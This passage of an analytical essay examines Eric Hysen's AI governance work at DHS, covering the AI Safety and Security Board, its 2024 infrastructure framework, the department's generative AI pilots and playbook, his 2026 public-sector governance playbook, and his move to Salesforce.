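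Critics objected to the number of technology executives on the Board. In ITPro's *Concerns raised over lack of open source representation*, the security researcher Joseph Thacker saw a lack of open-source representation and warned of a conflict of interest. Companies that keep their models closed would gain if the government discouraged open-source models as unsafe. Mayorkas had said it was very important to include the key developers of such a powerful tool, which is a good reason to hear from them but does not address the concern about their incentives.

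Maginative's *DHS Establishes AI Safety and Security Board with Industry Leaders* raised concerns about regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules for their own benefit. The article also questioned the absence of Meta, then the leading provider of open models. Mayorkas told FedScoop that he had left out social media companies because what they do was not central to the Board's work. That reason applies to Meta as the owner of Facebook, but it does not explain why he passed over the company as an AI developer.

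### The framework of November 2024

The Board's main product was the Roles and Responsibilities Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure, which DHS published on 14 November 2024. It divides the work of making AI safe among five groups.

Cloud and computing providers should protect the environments in which developers build AI, for instance by vetting suppliers, according to WashingtonExec (2024). AI developers should design their models securely and test them for dangerous capabilities, bias and other weaknesses. Infrastructure operators should secure their environments, insist on responsible design, manage data properly, deploy AI safely and monitor its performance and effects, according to WaterISAC, which shares security information among water utilities. Civil society groups should help develop standards and study how to evaluate AI.

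Government should protect people's rights, respond in emergencies and use AI to improve infrastructure, according to Federal News Network's *DHS unveils ‘practical’ AI responsibilities for critical infrastructure*. Government could also advance standards through laws and regulation, but the framework itself was voluntary for everyone.

The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) called the framework "targeted and practical", and dividing duties by group makes it easier to see who should do what. But the framework has the same gap as the earlier templates. CISA officials told GAO that it covers the impact of a failure but not its likelihood.

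Voluntary duties also work worst at careless companies, where people need them most. These companies can ignore the framework, while careful ones may already do most of what it recommends. A power company pays the full cost of testing an AI system, but its customers suffer much of the harm from a blackout, so it may test less than they would want.

Mayorkas answered that industry had helped to make the guidance practical and that all 23 of the Board's members at the time supported it. Federal News Network reported that he expected them to follow it and persuade others to do the same. This was a fair reason to expect the large technology companies on the Board to adopt the guidance, but a much weaker reason to expect small utilities to, since they had no seat and may have few staff who understand AI.

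### After January 2025

Mayorkas hoped the Board would survive the change of administration. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump took office, the acting secretary, Benjamine Huffman, dismissed the members of every DHS advisory committee. In his letter, Huffman gave the reason as "eliminating the misuse of resources", Reuters reported. Nine days later, a senator on the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2025) called the dismissals "brash and shortsighted" and urged the new secretary, Kristi Noem, to reinstate the members or quickly appoint others.

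Noem abolished the Board instead, effective 7 March 2025, under an order from Trump to cut unnecessary advisory bodies. DHS's *Notice of Termination of Discretionary Federal Advisory Committees* (2025) also ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, where government and infrastructure companies discussed security. Losing the council may have mattered more to utilities, because it had included the electricity and water sectors that the Board left out.

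CISA's *Partner AI Publications* lists the framework among DHS publications, and the department does not seem to have withdrawn it. Mayorkas predicted that it "will endure", and it has as a published document. But DHS meant to revise it as the industry changed, and the Board that helped write it no longer exists. It is also hard to know how many companies follow the framework, because it is voluntary.

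## Hysen's advice on how governments should govern AI

DHS had no power over state benefits offices or water companies, so outside the department Hysen could only advise. He began advising other governments while in office, but gave his fullest advice in 2026, after he had left.

### The chief AI officer's job

In March 2024 Hysen told a cybersecurity conference that "you can't just create a head of AI in isolation", MeriTalk reported. He expected nearly all software to include AI eventually. If he is right, a chief AI officer working alone would have to oversee nearly all of an agency's software, which is too much for one office. Hysen therefore wanted agencies to also strengthen the chief information officer's core staff, the people who manage data, and the people who design services and check that the public can use them.

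He also said that a chief AI officer most needs to understand the agency's operations deeply, as well as the technology. For instance, someone who knows that a border officer has less than a minute per car can see that a tool that takes two minutes is useless there.

Hysen's list includes only offices that help an agency build or run AI. It omits the privacy and civil rights offices, whose job is partly to object to it. The inspector general later found gaps in the work of both offices at DHS.

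Hysen's main effort to add expertise was the AI Corps, a planned team of 50 specialists that he and Mayorkas began recruiting in February 2024. They modelled it on the US Digital Service, which Hysen had helped to found. The first ten hires included a former Google manager who had worked on election misinformation at YouTube and a former chief technology officer of the US Naval Observatory, according to DHS. By the end of October the Corps had 31 members, and DHS still hoped to reach 50 by the end of the year, according to Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden’s AI order* (2024).

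More than 2,000 people had applied by March, so a lack of interest doesn't explain the 19 empty posts. Even a full Corps would have had only one specialist for every 5,200 of the department's 260,000 personnel. Those specialists could build some tools and help with difficult projects, but, as Hysen had argued, ordinary offices would still have to do most of the work.

### Three pilots and the 2025 playbook

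On 7 January 2025, DHS published a playbook on generative AI for federal, state and local officials. It drew on three pilots that the department had announced in March 2024 and tested by October.

One pilot trained immigration officers to interview refugees, which takes about three hours per applicant. Experienced officers had often left their normal work to play the refugee in practice interviews. In the pilot, a trainee typed questions and a language model answered as the applicant, according to Washington Technology's *DHS generative AI pilot embraces hiccups of emerging tech* (2024). Michael Boyce, the director of the AI Corps, was happy for the model to make things up, because real interviews go through interpreters and are full of confusion and inconsistent details.

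Officers liked the tool. MeriTalk reported that David Larrimore, a senior DHS technology official, agreed with an IBM executive that this pilot was probably the most successful of the three. But the job was unusually easy for generative AI, because an invented answer does little damage in a practice interview and may even make it more realistic, while in most government work it is a mistake. Officers' approval also doesn't show that they became better interviewers. DHS could check this by having assessors score real interviews without knowing how each officer had trained. This would be worth checking because trainees who practise on random inconsistencies might learn to clear up confusion, or might learn to suspect everyone of lying.

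Homeland Security Investigations, which investigates smuggling and child exploitation, used language models to summarise reports and find key words across documents. It found that open-source models gave it the flexibility to experiment and measure results. In the playbook, DHS claimed that this tool had helped detect fentanyl networks and advance child exploitation cases, according to FedScoop's *DHS reveals new artificial intelligence playbook*. The benefit is hard to judge without knowing how often the tool made errors, such as leaving an important name out of a summary. The seizures that Hysen described to Congress are hard to judge for the same reason.

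The third pilot, at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), helped communities draft plans for reducing the damage from floods, storms and other hazards. Local governments need an approved plan to qualify for grant programs that allocated more than $3 billion in fiscal year 2023, according to FEMA's *Planning Assistant for Resilient Communities (PARC) Pilot Project*. Communities in two FEMA regions took online training and used the tool with publicly available plans and documents. DHS concluded that users first needed to understand AI better and give feedback, and FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order* said the project still appeared preliminary. The result is modest but useful for other governments, because a small town that needs help writing a plan may also need help spotting errors in a draft.

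Larrimore said the hardest part of the pilots was the department's own data, which "was garbage" and took his colleagues a lot of hard work to make usable. This is good evidence for Hysen's view that a head of AI needs a strong data office.

The playbook sets out seven steps (DHS 2025): choose uses that serve the agency's mission, win support inside the organisation, use existing tools, use AI responsibly, measure progress, train and hire staff, and ask users for feedback. Much of this applies to any technology project, but the details are more helpful. The law firm Alston & Bird highlights the advice to keep pilots narrow and to define success before they start, which makes it harder to declare a disappointing pilot a success afterwards. DHS also notes that open-weight models, which an agency can download and run itself, may cost less than models bought through existing cloud contracts.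 Officials can copy a template for proposing a pilot and a sample dashboard for tracking one, according to Government Technology's *DHS Releases Playbook for Public-Sector AI Deployment*.

The advice on human review is weaker. DHS told agencies not to use generative AI as the sole basis for critical decisions, but an official who glances at an answer and agrees with it arguably meets that standard.

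FedScoop called the playbook a "victory lap" for Mayorkas, who left office that month. The timing supports that description, though agencies can still use the templates. Hysen said in the department's announcement that he wanted other agencies to use AI to help their missions while protecting people's rights and privacy.

### The playbook of 2026

After leaving DHS, Hysen wrote *Best Practices in Public-Sector AI Governance: A Practitioner's Playbook* as an executive fellow at the University of California, Berkeley. The guide came out by April 2026. MeriTalk reported that he compared 66 AI policies from US public bodies, interviewed ten federal, state, local and international leaders, and drew on his experience at DHS.

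Hysen found that 43 states had some capacity to govern AI, with "wide variation in scope, structure, and transparency". Many of the programs had few staff. In late 2024, the National Conference of State Legislatures had counted at least 30 states with guidance on their agencies' use of AI, according to StateTech (2025). The two counts measure different things, because a state can have guidance without anyone to apply it, or an AI office without published guidance.

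Hysen's view of risk had also broadened. He used CISA's three categories of attacks and failures but added that governments must consider the "subtle, cumulative ways" in which AI shapes people's decisions, wellbeing and trust, according to StateScoop's *States move to formalize AI governance as adoption expands, report finds*. This is closer to the question Higgins asked him in 2023 about whether officers who rely on AI lose their instincts.

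### Minimum viable governance

Hysen advises governments to adopt "minimum viable governance", which means starting with a small set of core rules and processes and extending them later. The phrase echoes the software industry's "minimum viable product", a first version with just enough features to be useful.

The researchers Jennifer Jewer and Nadège Levallet use the same phrase, according to MIT Sloan. They mean by it just enough governance to keep risks under control, so that an organisation stays free to seize opportunities. Their briefing for MIT CISR, a research centre on information systems, draws on earlier research and an in-depth case study of a single organisation in a highly regulated setting, so the idea is plausible but has little evidence behind it so far.

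Minimum viable governance differs from weak governance because it must be effective. A policy that nobody enforces is weak, however long it is. A two-page policy can be enough if it requires a test before launch and names somebody who can switch the system off.

Hysen's first two technology-specific policies at DHS didn't cover ICE's Hurricane Score, which shows how starting small can go wrong. A government that starts with a few rules therefore also needs a rule that covers everything else, such as a ban on using AI in decisions about individuals until somebody has tested it. It should also set a date for adding more rules, because otherwise it may never add them.

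### A benefits chatbot in five stages

Hysen divides AI governance into five stages. Suppose a state agency wants a chatbot to answer questions about food aid. The figures in this example are invented.

Hysen recommends that the state begin its AI policy with a vision of what AI could achieve, such as letting people get help with food aid at any hour. The agency would then write a few core rules: test the chatbot before launch, keep case files out of it, and let people reach a human. Hysen also recommends standard definitions, because agencies that define AI differently can't compare their lists. He advises updating policies regularly but not too often, since staff can't follow rules that change every month.

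**Leadership and resourcing.** Hysen advises agencies to put one person in charge of AI, whatever their job title. He wants a governance board to keep departments working towards the same goals without managing each project. The board might settle a dispute between the benefits and privacy offices, for example, but would not edit a chatbot's answers. He also wants visible support from senior leaders, and networks in which staff share what they learn. One agency's chatbot team could then warn another's about mistakes it has already made.

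**Intake and inventory.** Hysen tells agencies to distinguish AI systems from their use cases. For example, a single chatbot might tell people when an office opens and whether they qualify for food aid. The second use can do far more harm, so the agency should ask more questions about it. Hysen would collect this information early and repeatedly. Repeating the process matters because the vendor may later replace the chatbot's underlying model with one that answers differently. He would also build checks into purchasing, budgeting and security reviews, so that any attempt to buy a chatbot triggers a review.

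**Risk assessment and management.** The agency sorts uses into tiers of risk, writes an impact assessment and keeps monitoring the chatbot after launch. Suppose the chatbot answers 20,000 questions a month and gets 96% right. Of these, 15,000 are about opening hours, which it answers with 99% accuracy, and 5,000 are about eligibility for food aid, which it answers with 87% accuracy. It therefore gives 150 wrong answers about opening hours and 650 about eligibility. An agency that assessed only the system as a whole would miss the higher error rate on eligibility.

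Hysen wants governments to publish what they do and keep talking to the people affected. The agency could list the chatbot in a public inventory, publish its error rates and ask claimants to try it. But an inventory entry wouldn't help a mother who never applies because the chatbot wrongly told her she didn't qualify. She gets no refusal letter, so she has nothing to appeal. The chatbot would have to tell her during the conversation that its answer is not a decision and that she can still apply. Shah's complaint about undisclosed AI at DHS raises much the same problem.

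The example shows that Hysen's advice is practical, especially his distinction between systems and uses. It also shows that a light process saves effort mainly on low-risk uses. The eligibility answers need almost as much care as they would under a heavier process.

### Do light processes bring faster progress?

Hysen concludes that AI oversight has no single blueprint, but that the governments making the fastest progress share five traits. They have a vision tied to their mission, accountable and well-resourced leaders, and processes that are "lightweight but reliable". They also use risk assessments to set priorities, and they publish and consult continuously.

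Whether this is true depends on what counts as progress. If progress means putting rules in place, light processes would be faster almost by definition, since short rules take less time to write. If it means using more AI, light processes would probably also do better, but greater use wouldn't show whether the AI caused harm. The interesting claim is that light processes lead to better services without more mistakes. Policy documents can't establish that, because they record what governments intended to do.

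A list of what successful governments have in common is also weak evidence of what made them successful. Suppose eight of the ten fastest states use light processes, but so do 32 of the other 40. The share is 80% in both groups, so the comparison gives no evidence that light processes make states faster. Even if the fastest states used them more often, something else could explain their speed. Skilled technology offices may help states both keep their processes light and launch good services, in which case a state that copied only the light processes would gain little.

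The ten interviews can help explain how a process works, but leaders have reasons to speak well of their own programs. The phrase "lightweight but reliable" is also hard to prove wrong, because anyone can say that a lightweight process that failed was not reliable. A better study would follow states that simplify their reviews and compare them with similar states that don't, measuring both how long it takes to launch a service and how many errors reach the public.

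Hysen wrote a guide for practitioners, and an experienced official's judgement is still useful where better evidence doesn't exist. But his claim about speed deserves less confidence than his advice on inventories, which an agency can check against its own systems.

StateScoop named several states whose work resembles the recommendations. Pennsylvania, for instance, barred employees in its generative AI pilot from entering sensitive or personally identifiable information, much as Hysen had limited DHS staff to public information. The resemblance suggests that the advice is workable, but the states may not have adopted it from Hysen, since Pennsylvania's governor had ordered agencies to explore the technology in 2023.

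Some scholars put less weight on speed. Régis, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, advises governments to go "slow and steady, while being ambitious from the start", according to The University Network's *New Blueprint Shows Governments How to Govern Responsibly With AI*. She and her co-authors agree with Hysen on much else, including clear accountability and starting from the problem a service needs to solve. They also recommend planning for when things go wrong and keeping balanced relationships with private vendors.

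### His post at Salesforce

Hysen works for a vendor, which is relevant to his advice. *Ex-DHS AI Chief Joins Salesforce's Legal Team As Tech Exec* (DeRosa, 2025) reports that he joined Salesforce in August 2025. He is its chief AI and transformation officer for legal and corporate affairs, so his main task is to bring AI into Salesforce's own legal, compliance, government and public affairs work. But he also said he was excited to work with customers "in both the public and private sectors", according to GovCon Wire.

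Those customers appear to include the Transportation Security Administration, part of his old department. *TSA uses AI agent to respond to 100,000 traveler conversations per month* (Robles, 2026) reports that the agency's AI agent handles that many conversations, and that Salesforce says it resolves 96% of inquiries without passing them to a human. The 96% may include wrong answers, since a traveller who believes one has no reason to ask for a human.

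A company that sells AI to governments benefits when they buy it faster and with fewer checks. It also benefits from standard definitions, because it can then prepare the same paperwork for every state. But some of Hysen's advice creates work for vendors, such as repeated requests for information and monitoring after launch. He had also argued for wider use of AI since at least 2023, so his job does not explain his views. His job is still a good reason to want independent evidence that light processes bring faster progress, because this claim is where his advice most closely matches his employer's interests. MeriTalk mentioned his job at Salesforce, but StateScoop introduced him only as a former DHS official.
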